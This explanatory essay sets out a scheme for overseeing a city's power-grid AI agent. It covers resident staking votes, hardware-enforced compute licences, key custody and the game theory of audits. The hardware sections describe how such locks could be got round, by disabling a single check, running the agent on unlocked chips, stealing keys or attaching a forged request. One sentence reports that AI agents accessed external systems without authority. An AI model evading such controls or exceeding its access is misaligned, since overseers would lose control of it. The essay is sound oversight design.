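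|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 36 | 100 | 36 | 64 | 30 | Starts |
| 2 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 36 | 64 | 36 | 28 | 10 | Continues |
| 3 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 36, 4 | 64 | 64 | 0 | 10 | Halts |

In the second quarter, a backer drops out. The remaining difference of 28 is too small to start the agent but large enough to keep it running. In the third quarter, a second objector contributes only 4, which raises *S*⁻ from 36 to (6 + 2)² = 64 and stops the agent. If that objector dropped out in the fourth quarter, the difference would return to 28, but the agent would stay off because restarting it requires 30. The two margins keep a city from switching its grid agent on and off every quarter over small changes in turnout.

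Chandra and colleagues want a halt to trigger a pause and a review with due process. An instant kill switch would make deployers less willing to join and would tempt people to manipulate it.

### Three results and what they assume

The first result is that a resident whom the agent would harm does best, if she stakes at all, to stake against it. For example, she might face a harm of 5, stake 3, and be due a bonus of 1 if the vote failed. If the agent runs, she suffers the harm and loses her stake, for a total of −8. If it does not run, she gets her stake back and gains 1. The second outcome is better for her whatever the sizes of the harm, stake and bonus.

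A backer's support is honest only if his stake plus his bonus does not exceed the agent's value to him. A shopkeeper who values the agent at 7 and stakes 4 early, with a bonus of 4 if the vote fails, gains 7 − 4 = 3 if the agent runs and 4 if it does not. He would rather the vote failed, and would do better to put his stake on "halt". With the late bonus of 1, he gains 3 if the agent runs and 1 if it does not, so he prefers it to run. Under the 2016 securities, stake plus bonus equals the number of securities the backer receives, so the market must never issue him more securities than the agent is worth to him. This is the limit on Zubrickas's bonus pool, applied to one person.

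The result covers only which side a resident picks for a given stake, not whether the resident will want to stake anything. It also assumes that nobody who gains from the agent on balance can receive compensation for harm. This is doubtful, since a household may gain from cheaper power in most quarters and lose badly in one. Only harmed households that staked on "halt" share the bond, and the size of the stake does not affect the share. Suppose a $20 million bond would be split among 10,000 harmed households, $2,000 each, and a household puts its chance of being one of them at 5%. A $1 stake on "halt" is then worth $100 to it on average, even if it likes the agent. Ten thousand such stakes would add up to effective support of 100 million against the agent. Compensating everyone harmed, whether or not they had staked, would remove this motive.

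The second result is that people stake as soon as they arrive. Only the totals at the deadline count, so waiting cannot change the outcome and can only shrink the bonus. But the argument assumes that the size of each stake is fixed and that nobody reacts to when others stake. A shopkeeper who waits may find that others have already secured the authorisation, so he can keep his 4 and loses nothing by giving up the bonus, which pays out only if the vote fails. An objector who waits may learn that the case is hopeless. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not account for such reactions, a limit their design shares with the 2016 securities.

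The third result, the main theorem, gives the condition on which the agent runs. Each person has a capacity, the most they would stake, equal to what the agent gains or costs them minus their bonus. Write *Φ*⁺ and *Φ*⁻ for the effective support that each side would have if everyone staked to capacity. An agent that was not running last quarter then starts if and only if

*Φ*⁺ ≥ *H*⁰ and *Φ*⁺ − *Φ*⁻ ≥ *κ*ₛₜₐᵣₜ.

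Each side's *Φ* is its total capacity multiplied by its effective number of backers. Five equal backers count as 5, and a lone objector counts as 1. Five backers with capacities of 16, 1, 1, 1 and 1 have a total capacity of 20 and an effective support of (4 + 4)² = 64. Since 64 is 3.2 times 20, they count as 3.2 backers. This is why Chandra and colleagues describe the decision as following breadth of support rather than wealth.

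This theorem, like Bagnoli and Lipman's, requires complete information, which is much less plausible for a city than for two neighbours. It also applies only to a selected equilibrium, one that no group of residents could improve on by acting together. Suppose that nine residents would each lose 4 from the agent and can stake at most 4. Together they have effective support of (9 × 2)² = 324, enough to stop anything that five backers with capacities of 4 can raise. But suppose the backers have staked 2 each, just enough to reach the floor of 50, and each of the nine expects the others to stay silent. One objector alone can reduce the difference only from 50 to 46, and would lose the 4 staked. All nine therefore stay silent, the agent runs, and no individual can gain by changing course. The theorem excludes this outcome because the nine could agree to act together, which is realistic for nine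 people on one street and less so for ten thousand households.

A third assumption, the revelation property, is that each person is willing to stake up to their capacity and no more. Chandra and colleagues adopt it from the earlier crowdfunding designs without proving it again.

### A losing objector pays

One step in the proof of the main theorem fails. To show that the agent runs when support is strong enough, Chandra and colleagues have every objector stake to capacity, then argue that a refund leaves an objector who cannot change the result no worse off for having staked. But their settlement rule refunds stakes only when the agent does not run. When it runs, the scheme spends every stake, for and against, on compute and oversight. The lone objector in the example suffers a harm of 36 and also loses a stake of 36, ending at −72 instead of −36. An objector who expected to lose would stake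 nothing, or a token amount to qualify for compensation.

The agent's authorisation then becomes unstable. If the objector stakes nothing, the five backers need only reach the floor of 50, so they cut their stakes from 4 to 2. But the objector can then stake 36 against their 50, which reduces the difference to 14, stops the agent and gets the objector's money back. If everyone stakes at once, as the proof in effect assumes, no fixed set of stakes is an equilibrium in which the agent runs.

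The decision can still match the theorem's prediction if the objector moves last and everyone can see the stakes. The backers would then raise their effective support to 66, by staking 2.64 each, because that leaves a difference of 30 even if the objector stakes the full 36. Seeing this, the objector stays out and the agent runs. Setting the floor at 66 would also stabilise the vote, but the designer would have to know in advance how strong the opposition could be.

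Neither fix deals with a second, more serious flaw. An objector who stops the agent gets the whole stake back with a bonus, so the harm the objector faces doesn't limit the stake. A wealthy objector can therefore veto the agent for free, although the scheme is meant to keep wealth from deciding the vote. Suppose the agent would cost a landlord only 1, and he has 80 to spare. The five backers can together reach at most 100. If he stakes 71, they lead by at most 29, so the agent stays off and he gets his 71 back. The theorem predicts that the agent runs, by 100 against 1, but only because it assumes that objectors never stake more than the harm they face. Damle and colleagues derived that cap for a rule under which winning objectors must pay, and the 2026 model keeps the cap without the payment.

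The remedy is to return to the 2019 settlement, in which each side pays when it wins. The table compares the two rules, excluding any compensation for harm.

| Who and under which rule | Payoff if the agent runs | Payoff if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Backer, both rules | value − stake | bonus |
| Objector, 2026 rule | −harm − stake | bonus |
| Objector, 2019 rule | −harm + bonus | −stake |

Under the 2019 rule, an objector who is going to lose gets the stake back plus a bonus, and so has good reason to stake to capacity, as the proof requires. The landlord would have to pay 71 to avoid a harm of 1, so he would not try. With complete information and backers who stake just enough, the authorisation is again an equilibrium, and the objectors' stakes show how much they stand to lose.

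The repair has drawbacks. Honest objection loses its special status, because an objector must now also keep stake plus bonus below the harm. Somebody has to fund a bonus for the losing side every quarter, whereas in the streetlight game nobody ever collected one. A backer who is sure that the agent will run without his help could stake against it to collect the bonus, so the bonus should be small. People who succeed in stopping an agent that would have hurt them also have to pay. A regulator who finds this objectionable could keep the 2026 refunds and instead cap what each person may stake on "halt". That would end the landlord's veto, but the regulator would then learn how many people object and very little about how strongly.

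### When many small gains outweigh a few large losses

In the first quarter's example, the backers gain 20 if their stakes equal their valuations, and the objector loses 36. The agent therefore makes the city 16 worse off, and the backers' entire gain would not be enough to compensate the objector.

The bias toward the side with more people is strong. When everyone on a side stakes the same amount, effective support is the stake multiplied by the square of the number of people. Suppose 100 households each gain 1 from the agent and 10 households each lose 30. The gains total 100 and the losses 300, but effective support is 10,000 for the agent and 3,000 against. Ignoring the margin, a side with ten times as many people wins until its opponents have 100 times as much at stake per person, or ten times as much in total.

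One defence of breadth-weighting is that it corrects for wealth. A rich resident can stake 36 over a mild annoyance, while 4 may be a lot of money to someone else. Chandra and colleagues concede that willingness to contribute differs from welfare and that the formula corrects only partly for wealth. Buterin and colleagues designed the formula to maximise total value rather than to be fair, and they assume that some other policy has already dealt with the distribution of resources.

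The free-riding argument for square roots does not carry over to the gate either. In quadratic funding, people do not give what a project is worth to them. In equilibrium the square root of each contribution is proportional to the contributor's marginal value, so adding up the roots adds up the values. If stakes on the grid agent worked the same way, a stake of 36 would indicate a harm of 6 and each stake of 4 a benefit of 2. The backers would then gain 10 in total against a loss of 6, and letting the agent run would be correct. But the main theorem depends on the assumption that people stake their full valuation, which rules out free-riding and so removes the best reason for using the formula. Under that assumption, a plain comparison of totals would give the efficient answer, and taking square roots could only move the decision away from it.

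Whether the formula is fair depends on why the stakes differ. Giving more weight to the number of people is reasonable if the large stakes belong mostly to rich people, but if they belong to people who would be badly hurt, it lets a majority shift harm onto them. A grid agent is closer to the second case, since five districts can vote to have the power cuts fall on a sixth. The authorised terms should therefore limit what any one district can lose, so that a vote cannot remove the limits.

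Another option is for residents to stake something other than money. *Negative votes in quadratic funding*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes quadratic voting, in which casting *n* votes for or against something costs *n*² and people may pay in tokens that everyone receives in equal number. Equal tokens would keep wealth from affecting the vote. However, residents would need other decisions to spend them on. Otherwise, everyone would put all their tokens on the grid agent, and the stakes would again not show how strongly each resident felt.

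### What trials have found

The evidence for the older parts of the design comes mostly from laboratory experiments. Cason and Zubrickas found that people respond to refund bonuses in the direction the theory predicts, but with systematic deviations. These fit a model in which people make mistakes but make costly ones less often. Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021), in *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, found that bonuses for early contributors raised the success rate, which gives some support to the second of the three results. The experiment shows that rewards for early pledges can work on people who see others' contributions come in, although all its participants were there to fund a project and had no reason to block it.

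The newest experiment comes a little closer to a situation with objectors. Marginal Revolution's *Breaking Ground* (2026) reports a study by the same three economists on the holdout problem, which arises when a buyer needs many separately owned assets, such as plots of land, and individual owners can refuse to sell. Offering a refund bonus to owners who agreed to take part helped. But owners in that study could refuse only on their own behalf, whereas a resident who stakes against the grid agent is trying to stop it for everyone.

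Quadratic funding has a longer record outside the laboratory. Gitcoin, a platform that funds open-source software, has run it in rounds for years. In its twenty-third round, Gitcoin reports, nearly 10,000 donors gave a little over $95,000, and sponsors added more than $600,000 across 235 projects, or about six dollars for each dollar donated. These rounds also depart from the theory. According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), organisers vet the projects by hand and fix the matching pool in advance, usually at $50,000 to $200,000. A fixed pool cannot always cover the matching amounts the formula sets, and *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) examines how much efficiency is lost as a result.

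Gitcoin's record shows that thousands of people will use its quadratic funding formula, and that someone has to check projects and participants by hand. It is weak evidence that the formula would produce good decisions about an agent, because a grant round divides up a sponsor's money and a poor choice wastes some of it. The closest field trial of a two-sided vote was Gitcoin's fifth round, which let donors vote against projects as well as for them in the media category, but not in the technology one. A negative vote could reduce a project's grant but could not stop the project, and losing the vote did not expose anyone to a harm such as a power cut.

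## Turning the decision into a compute licence

The result of the vote is effective support for the agent minus effective support against it. For the grid agent, this was 64 in the first quarter and 28 in the second. Chandra and colleagues use a formula to convert the result into a compute limit, which a signed licence delivers to the chip.

### From support to chip-hours

The release rule is

*β* = *D* × min(*Γ*, *ρ*(*S*⁺ − *S*⁻, *μ*)).

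Here *β* is the compute the agent gets for the quarter, *D* is 1 if the vote authorised it and 0 if not, and *Γ* is the safety ceiling. The function *ρ* rises with net support, and *μ* is a subsidy that sets how much compute a given level of support releases. A public compute pool, a foundation or the platform itself could provide the subsidy. The agent gets the smaller of the ceiling and the amount its support has earned.

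An authorised agent can still get too little compute to do its job. Write *h*⁰ for the least it needs in a quarter (the capital *H*⁰ is the participation floor). If the ceiling is at least *h*⁰, Chandra and colleagues prove that every authorised agent gets enough exactly when

*ρ*(*κ*ₕₐₗₜ, *μ*) ≥ *h*⁰.

The condition uses the halt margin because that is the lowest level of support at which a running agent may continue. An agent that gets enough compute at that level also gets enough at any higher level.

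Chandra and colleagues leave the shape of *ρ* open and give no figures. Suppose the grid agent needs 4,000 chip-hours a quarter, a little less than two chips running day and night, and the ceiling is 12,000. Suppose also that *ρ* is a straight line that releases *μ* chip-hours for each point of net support. A designer who thinks only about starting the agent might set *μ* at 140, since the start margin of 30 points then releases 4,200 chip-hours, enough for the first quarter. If residents then vote to continue by a margin of 28 points, the agent gets 3,920 chip-hours and stops about two days before the end of the second quarter. A margin of 10 points would release only enough for a month. To meet the condition, *μ* has to be at least 400, so that a 10-point margin releases the full 4,000.

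| Net support | 140 per point | 400 per point | 3,000 plus 100 per point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,400 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| 28 | 3,920 | 11,200 | 5,800 |
| 30 | 4,200 | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| 64 | 8,960 | 12,000 | 9,400 |

At 400 per point, any vote that starts the agent releases the full 12,000, so the size of the majority no longer affects the agent's scale. In the last column, compute starts from a base amount and rises more slowly, which meets the condition and still gives a larger majority more compute.

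Raising the participation floor would not solve the problem. Effective support of 500 for and 490 against easily clears a floor of 50, but net support is only 10.

### What the licence contains

Chandra and colleagues give the licence four fields: the model, the budget, the dates and a policy. The grid agent's second licence might specify the utility's load-allocation model, a budget of 5,800 chip-hours, dates of 1 April to 30 June, and a policy listing the tools the agent may call.

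The signer uses a private key, which is a secret number, to compute a signature from the text of the licence. The chip stores the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them. If the utility changed one digit of the budget, the signature would no longer match and the chip would reject the licence.

A genuine licence could still be reused or copied, so *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes two more fields. A licence number that increases with each issue stops the utility from reusing an old licence, and a device number stops it from loading one licence onto multiple chips. The chip can make all these checks offline.

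If a chip checked its licence in only one place, an attacker could bypass the licence by disabling that check. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip, each controlling a minor but necessary function such as addition or data routing. Each block keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on, rises when a valid licence arrives and falls with each operation. When the allowance is zero, the function stops working. To use the chip without a licence, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of the area of an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre AI chip.

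These blocks enforce the budget but not the rest of the licence. They count operations regardless of which model is running, and Petrie lists licences for specific models as future work.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more capable design, with a second processor beside the AI chip inside a tamper-proof enclosure. This processor can read everything that goes in and out and apply rules about what may run. Chandra and colleagues rely on it to enforce the safety ceiling, so even a properly signed licence cannot exceed it. The protection is only as good as the control over the processor's rules. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states set and update those rules.

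### The slow loop and the fast loop

The slow loop runs once a quarter and needs people and a network. Residents vote, the signer issues a licence and the utility loads it. The fast loop runs whenever the agent computes. The chip subtracts the work from the remaining budget and stops at zero. Chandra and colleagues require the fast loop to run without contacting the slow one. If the chip had to contact the city before every plan, the grid agent would fail in a storm that brought down the network, when the city would need it most.

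The budget must be in a unit the hardware can count. Chandra and colleagues suggest arithmetic operations, tokens (the chunks of text a language model reads and writes), running time or tool calls. O'Gara and colleagues add energy and memory traffic, and note that counting several quantities at once makes tampering harder. The grid agent does harm through the switching orders it sends, so a limit on tool calls would come closer to limiting harm than a limit on chip-hours. But a basic cycle counter cannot count tool calls, so this limit would need something like the second processor.

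Restarts are also a problem for a quarterly licence. Under Petrie's design the allowance returns to zero when the chip loses power, so a routine reboot in week three would erase what was left of the quarter's allowance. The signer needs a way to reissue the unused part without another vote. Petrie's calculations assume about two licences a day, and he suggests making each one valid for several days so that a network failure does not stop the chip. One quarterly vote would then authorise a series of short licences.

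The second problem is leftover compute, because an allowance that falls only with use has no end date. If the utility receives 5,800 chip-hours, uses 4,000 and then loses the next vote, it has 1,800 left, enough to run the agent for almost six more weeks. An expiry date prevents this only if the chip has a clock that the utility cannot set back. Short licences are a simpler fix, provided the signer replaces only the compute that the agent has used.

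The signer learns that amount from attestation, which can also show whether the run stayed within basic procedures, such as calling only approved tools. The chip signs the attestation report with its own private key. O'Gara and colleagues point out that an owner who could read the key could load it onto another chip and use that chip to sign the reports instead. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, tampering with the enclosure erases the key.

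The report should also include the number of the licence it belongs to. *Threat Model for Delegated Authority in AI-Mediated Systems* (Bucci, Caballero and Karp) describes a deployed system that signed permissions and requests separately, which let an attacker attach a different request to a valid permission. The operators fixed this by using one signature to cover both.

### Expiry and revocation

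Revoking a permission works only if the cancellation reaches the machine. Petrie argues that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that is shielded, disconnected and in an unknown place. An owner who expects a cancellation can also unplug the network cable. If the permission is a licence that expires, unplugging the cable only prevents the next licence from arriving. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes this kind of licensing as a pause button, because a government can halt chips it has already released by declining to renew their licences.

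Expiry also makes the overseer's threat to shut the agent down credible. Revoking a licence requires an official to order the shutdown and take the blame, so the utility can hope the official will back down. With expiry, the agent stops after a "no" vote because nobody signs a new licence.

Officials who want to avoid complaints can still renew the licence, but they would have to do so openly, by signing one that the published vote did not authorise.

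A licence that expires can lapse for bad reasons, such as a lost key or a signer on holiday. Stopping the agent is the usual safe default, but Bucci and colleagues allow an exception for safety-critical systems if the designers justify it explicitly. A power grid is close to that exception. The utility should therefore have human dispatchers or a fixed schedule ready to take over, and its licence should expire on a mild night rather than at a winter peak. The fallback also protects the residents' vote, because if halting the agent meant a blackout, the utility would know that they could not realistically vote to halt it.

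A licence that expires at the end of a quarter stays valid even if a fault appears in the second week. Bucci and colleagues say that authority should end when the reasons for it do, and that a time limit only shortens the period in which an outdated permission can do damage. With short licences, the signer could withhold the next one during a review. The terms would have to state who can order this and on what evidence, or the signer would have a veto that nobody had approved.

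### What the lock does not do

The lock cannot distinguish harmful from harmless uses of the computation within the budget. Petrie and colleagues give the example of a model that searches a computer system for security flaws, where the computation is the same whether the owner intends to repair the flaws or exploit them. The lock also cannot distinguish the grid agent's fair plans from its unfair ones, so the overseer has to do that.

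The utility could also avoid the lock by buying two chips without it and running the same agent on them. Petrie set out to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, and Petrie and colleagues expect hardware controls to govern only the most compute-intensive AI work. A city's grid agent runs far below that scale, as do many other agents that suit this kind of oversight. Defeating the locks on two chips is also much less work than defeating them on thousands.

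Against a small deployer, the lock therefore depends on the incentives around it. Running the agent on unlicensed chips takes the utility outside its terms and exposes it to uncapped liability, which deters it if the chance of having to pay is at least 3% a quarter. The city could raise that chance by adding a second lock to the grid's switching equipment, so that it accepted orders only with attestation from a licensed run. Two extra chips would then be useless unless the utility also altered the equipment, which an inspector could check for.

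Moderate physical security may be enough for this. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish attackers who don't mind being discovered from those who want to avoid it. A regulated utility with a bond at stake probably wants to avoid discovery, so seals and cameras that reveal tampering might deter it, even if they could not stop a government.

### Who holds the signing key

Anyone who has the private key can license a run on any chip that trusts it, up to the safety ceiling, so a thief could issue unlimited licences. If every copy of the key were destroyed, the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends keeping several encrypted backups in different places, though each backup could also be stolen.

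A **regulator** has legal powers and answers to the courts. But if it also inspects the utility, it would both judge the agent's conduct and control whether the agent runs, so it could keep the agent running after a "no" vote or stop it after a "yes". O'Gara and colleagues warn more generally that regulators with too much power over chips could abuse that power.

An **escrow agent** is a neutral third party that holds something for others and releases it under agreed conditions. It would sign whenever the published result met the formula, without making its own judgment about the grid. If the utility chose and paid the agent, the agent would have a reason not to upset the utility, so the city should hire it instead.

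With a **threshold of representatives**, a licence might need at least three of five people to sign together. Suppose each representative has a 10% chance in any quarter of being willing to sign an improper licence, and a 10% chance of being unreachable when a renewal is due. If these chances are independent, the results are as follows.

| Signatures needed | Chance that enough would sign an improper licence | Chance that a proper licence fails |
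|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

A single key holder with the same failings would have a 10% chance of each failure, so requiring three of five is better on both counts. The advantage shrinks if the representatives are likely to fail together, as five members of one city council would be if the same utility lobbied them all. The city could instead give one share each to the regulator, an escrow agent, a residents' group, a business association and the utility.

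Representatives might also refuse to sign because they disagree with the vote. When a licence needs three of five signatures, any three who refuse can stop an agent that the residents approved. The terms should therefore require representatives to follow the formula's result when signing, and the city should publish every licence so that anyone can compare it with that result.

The city may not be able to choose who holds the key. Petrie's design fixes the public key in the chip's circuits at the factory, so nobody can replace it later. The chipmaker or a national government would then choose whose signatures the chip accepts, years before any resident votes. A city could still run its own scheme if the national key holder delegated the power to sign for particular chips, but that key holder would have the final say. O'Gara and colleagues treat how to issue licences as mainly a policy question,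 and leave the design of a system with several issuers to further research.

### Permission systems in software

Companies already limit their agents through software. Reid and colleagues describe the harness, the program that runs an agent's loop of planning and acting, which can include checkpoints where a person must approve the next step. When one organisation governs every agent in a system, it also controls these checkpoints, so they restrict the agents but not the deployer. A utility that wants to move cuts onto protected districts can edit its own list of permissions, but it cannot sign its own compute licence.

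Software permissions can also fail to restrict the agent. Bucci and colleagues note that most systems carry on when they cannot complete a check, and that many check authority at the start of a session rather than before each action. People who get too many approval requests tend to grant broad permission to stop the interruptions. These weaknesses have practical consequences, since AI agents accessed external systems without authority in 2026.

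Unlike a chip that counts operations, software can examine what the agent is trying to do, so a rule in the grid's control software can block an order to cut power to a household on the ventilator register. The licence's policy field could require the utility to run this software, and attestation could show whether it was running. The utility could then no longer remove the rule without leaving evidence. Petrie and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI models in general, in which hardware runs a model only when specified safeguards are in place.

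### What exists in late 2026

The full compute licence is still a design, though some of its parts are in use. O'Gara and colleagues note that Intel On Demand already requires customers to buy licences to unlock certain chip functions. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design* (Petrie, 2024) argued that licensing could reach existing AI chips within a year through their firmware, the low-level software that controls a chip. Public documents suggested that the H100 already had the necessary security features. Petrie's later design with thousands of blocks would take much longer because it needs new hardware, which takes years to design and manufacture, and longer still to replace the chips already in use.

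Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool, introduced in 2025, verifies which chips a customer has and where they are. According to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*, it covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors, and Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use it. The tool could help an inspector confirm that the utility's licensed chips are where they should be, but it does not meter their use or stop them.

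The published security reviews examine designs on paper. O'Gara and colleagues based theirs on an August 2024 workshop that included hardware security researchers. They list tampering with the meter and bypassing the shutdown among the main threats, and do not settle whether the technology that protects a chip's start-up today is strong enough to protect licensing. Petrie's analysis of attacks is more detailed, but it assesses his own proposal.

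American chip law has also focused on location. The Chip Security Act would require advanced chips sent abroad to have a way to show whether anyone has diverted them illegally. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia did not confirm his account.

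Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reported in early December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill, which Congress still had to pass. The version of the act that a House committee passed in March gives the government a year to require basic mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, calculates that stronger ones might not become mandatory for about four years. Rehman has no legal training, but the one-year deadline is in the text quoted from the bill.

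The act would not provide the lock that the grid scheme needs, because it applies to exported chips and would only help to find them. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced processor to verify a licence before operating, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). If Congress passed that bill, and it covered chips used domestically and let a city's own signers issue the licences, the city could use the lock that chipmakers would already have to install.

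## Inspecting the deployer: audit rates and penalties

The chip cannot detect an unfair allocation plan, so the overseer has to inspect. Inspecting every quarter costs money, but if the overseer never inspected, the utility could breach and keep the extra 3. The designer has to choose how often the overseer inspects and how large the penalty is for a proven breach.

Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, analysed the same two choices for criminal law. The public decides how much to spend on police and courts, which affects the chance of catching and convicting an offender, and it decides how severe the punishment is. A rational offender weighs the gain against the expected punishment. For the utility, complying is at least as good as breaking the terms when

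*g* ≤ *a* × *F*,

where *g* is the gain from a breach, *a* the audit rate (the probability of an inspection in a given quarter) and *F* the fine. Suppose the terms set a fine of 15 for a proven breach, separate from the bond for harm, and an audit always uncovers a breach. The utility is then indifferent at an audit rate of 3/15, or 20%, and complies at any higher rate.

If an audit finds only 80% of breaches and the overseer imposes the fine in only half of the cases it proves, the audit rate has to rise to 3/(0.8 × 0.5 × 15), or 50%. Fines can be rare in practice. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of 1.3% for investigations by EU data-protection authorities that ended in a fine between 2018 and 2023, though some of the others may have found nothing wrong.

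Bad publicity, by contrast, strengthens the incentive to comply. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) add the loss of reputation to the fine. In their example, compliance costs 100 million rupees, the fine is 2.5 billion (the maximum under India's data-protection law for failing to safeguard data), and the assumed reputational loss is 1 billion. The firm complies once the chance of a breach that ends in a sanction exceeds 2.9%. They conclude that the regulator's ability to detect breaches matters more than the size of the fine.

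In Becker's condition, only the product of the audit rate and the fine matters. A fine of 150 would need an audit rate of just 2%. Large fines and rare audits could therefore secure compliance at low cost, provided that the overseer keeps auditing at the rate the designer chose.

### The inspection game

Suppose an audit lowers the overseer's payoff by 0.2 and catching a breach raises it by 1, by earning it credit with the public and the city council. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. The table gives the utility's payoff first and the overseer's second.

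| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Utility complies | 9, −0.2 | 9, 0 |
| Utility breaks the terms | −3, 0.8 | 12, 0 |

No cell of the table is an equilibrium. If the utility complies, the overseer would rather save the cost of the audit. If the overseer does not audit, the utility would rather break the terms, and then the overseer would rather audit, which makes the utility want to comply again. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, meaning that each side acts at random with a fixed probability that leaves the other side indifferent:

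- The utility is indifferent when 12 − 15*a* = 9, so the overseer audits 20% of the time.
- The overseer is indifferent when the chance of a breach times 1 equals the audit cost of 0.2, so the utility breaks the terms 20% of the time.

Over five years, the utility therefore breaks the terms in about four of twenty quarters. The overseer catches one breach in five, or about one every six years, so residents would see a record with almost no breaches.

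### Why a larger fine may not help

If the city doubles the fine to 30, the overseer's audit rate falls to 10% and the utility still breaks the terms 20% of the time. At the old audit rate, a breach would gain the utility 3 but lead to an expected fine of 6, so the utility would comply. The overseer would then find nothing and cut back on audits until the expected fine no longer exceeded the gain. The table shows how other changes affect the equilibrium.

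| Change | Audit rate | Quarters with a breach |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Fine doubled to 30 | 10% | 20% |
| Gain from a breach halved to 1.5 | 10% | 20% |
| Audit cost halved to 0.1 | 20% | 10% |
| Value of a catch doubled to 2 | 20% | 10% |

The utility's payoffs determine how often the overseer audits. How often the utility breaks the terms depends on the overseer's payoffs, so a city that wants fewer breaches should make audits cheaper or increase what the overseer gains from catching one.

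The political scientist George Tsebelis made this argument about crime and policing. *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (Tsebelis, 1989) distinguished deciding whether to go out without an umbrella from deciding whether to speed, because police respond to drivers but rain does not respond to anyone's plans. Tsebelis (1990) stated the result bluntly in its title, *Penalty has no Impact on Crime*. *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reached the same conclusion with two further models, one in which neither side has full information about the other and one in which they have more strategies to choose from.

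One weakness of the result is that it is a property of mixed equilibria, as *Crime and Punishment* (Weissing and Ostrom, 1991) discusses. In such an equilibrium, the utility earns 9 whatever it does, so it has no positive reason to break the terms exactly 20% of the time. It keeps to that rate only because any other rate would change what the overseer does.

The result also assumes that the fine does not affect what catching a breach is worth to the overseer. If the overseer kept the fine, catching a breach would be worth 15, and the utility would break the terms in only 0.2/15, or 1.3%, of quarters. Doubling the fine would halve that rate. In the model of Lin and colleagues, the auditor counts fines as income, and larger fines improve compliance, although each increase helps less than the last. But an overseer funded by fines has a reason to report breaches that did not happen.

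A further objection is that the overseer meets the same utility every quarter. Suppose each breach does harm of 5 and the overseer counts that harm as its own loss. In a single quarter, this gives the overseer no extra reason to audit, because the utility has already chosen whether to breach. Over many quarters, though, skipping an audit may lead the utility to think that audits have stopped. An overseer who audits slightly more than 20% of the time and keeps the utility honest loses about 0.04 a quarter, compared with 1 a quarter in the mixed equilibrium. At a discount factor of 0.9, that difference over all future quarters is worth about 8.6 today, far more than the 0.2 saved by skipping one audit.

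Laboratory experiments give some reason to doubt that either side would calculate so exactly. A model of occasional mistakes fitted Cason and Zubrickas's results. To apply it here, let the utility's odds of breaking the terms be *e* to the power (3 − *F* × *a*) and the overseer's odds of auditing be *e* to the power 5(*v* − 0.2), where *F* is the fine, *a* is the audit rate and *v* is the breach rate. With a fine of 15, the utility breaks the terms in 8% of quarters and the overseer audits 36% of the time. With a fine of 30, breaches fall to 0.5% of quarters and audits to 27%, so the larger fine does deter. The numbers in the exponents are invented and the experiments had no inspectors, so this gives reason to be cautious about the paradox but does not refute it.

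### Committing to an audit rate

Suppose instead that the overseer commits to auditing 21% of the time, whatever it expects to find. Breaking the terms now earns the utility 12 − 0.21 × 15 = 8.85, less than the 9 it gets by complying, so it complies every quarter. The audits cost 0.21 × 0.2, or about 0.04 a quarter. The overseer spends almost the same amount in the mixed equilibrium, where the utility breaks the terms one quarter in five. Without commitment, the overseer audits only if it expects the gain from catching breaches to cover the cost, so audits continue only if the utility sometimes breaks the terms.

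The designer should set the rate well above the minimum, because only the utility knows exactly what a breach is worth to it. If a breach is worth 5 instead of 3, the required rate is 33%. A rate of 40% would deter any breach worth less than 6 and would cost 0.08 a quarter.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, study an overseer who commits to an audit policy when facing many parties who may lie to get a benefit. One of their examples is an American welfare programme that pays only applicants who report less than $2,000 in assets. The overseer announces an audit probability for each possible report. The applicants then choose what to report, and Das and colleagues assume they settle on whichever equilibrium is worst for the overseer.

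The overseer should set the audit rate above 20% because at exactly 20% the utility is indifferent between complying and breaking the terms, and the overseer has to assume that it will break them. Any rate above 20% secures compliance, but no single rate is the best, because 20.1% costs less than 21% and 20.01% costs less still. Das and colleagues prove that the same thing can happen in their game, and they give a fast algorithm that comes as close to the optimum as the overseer likes.

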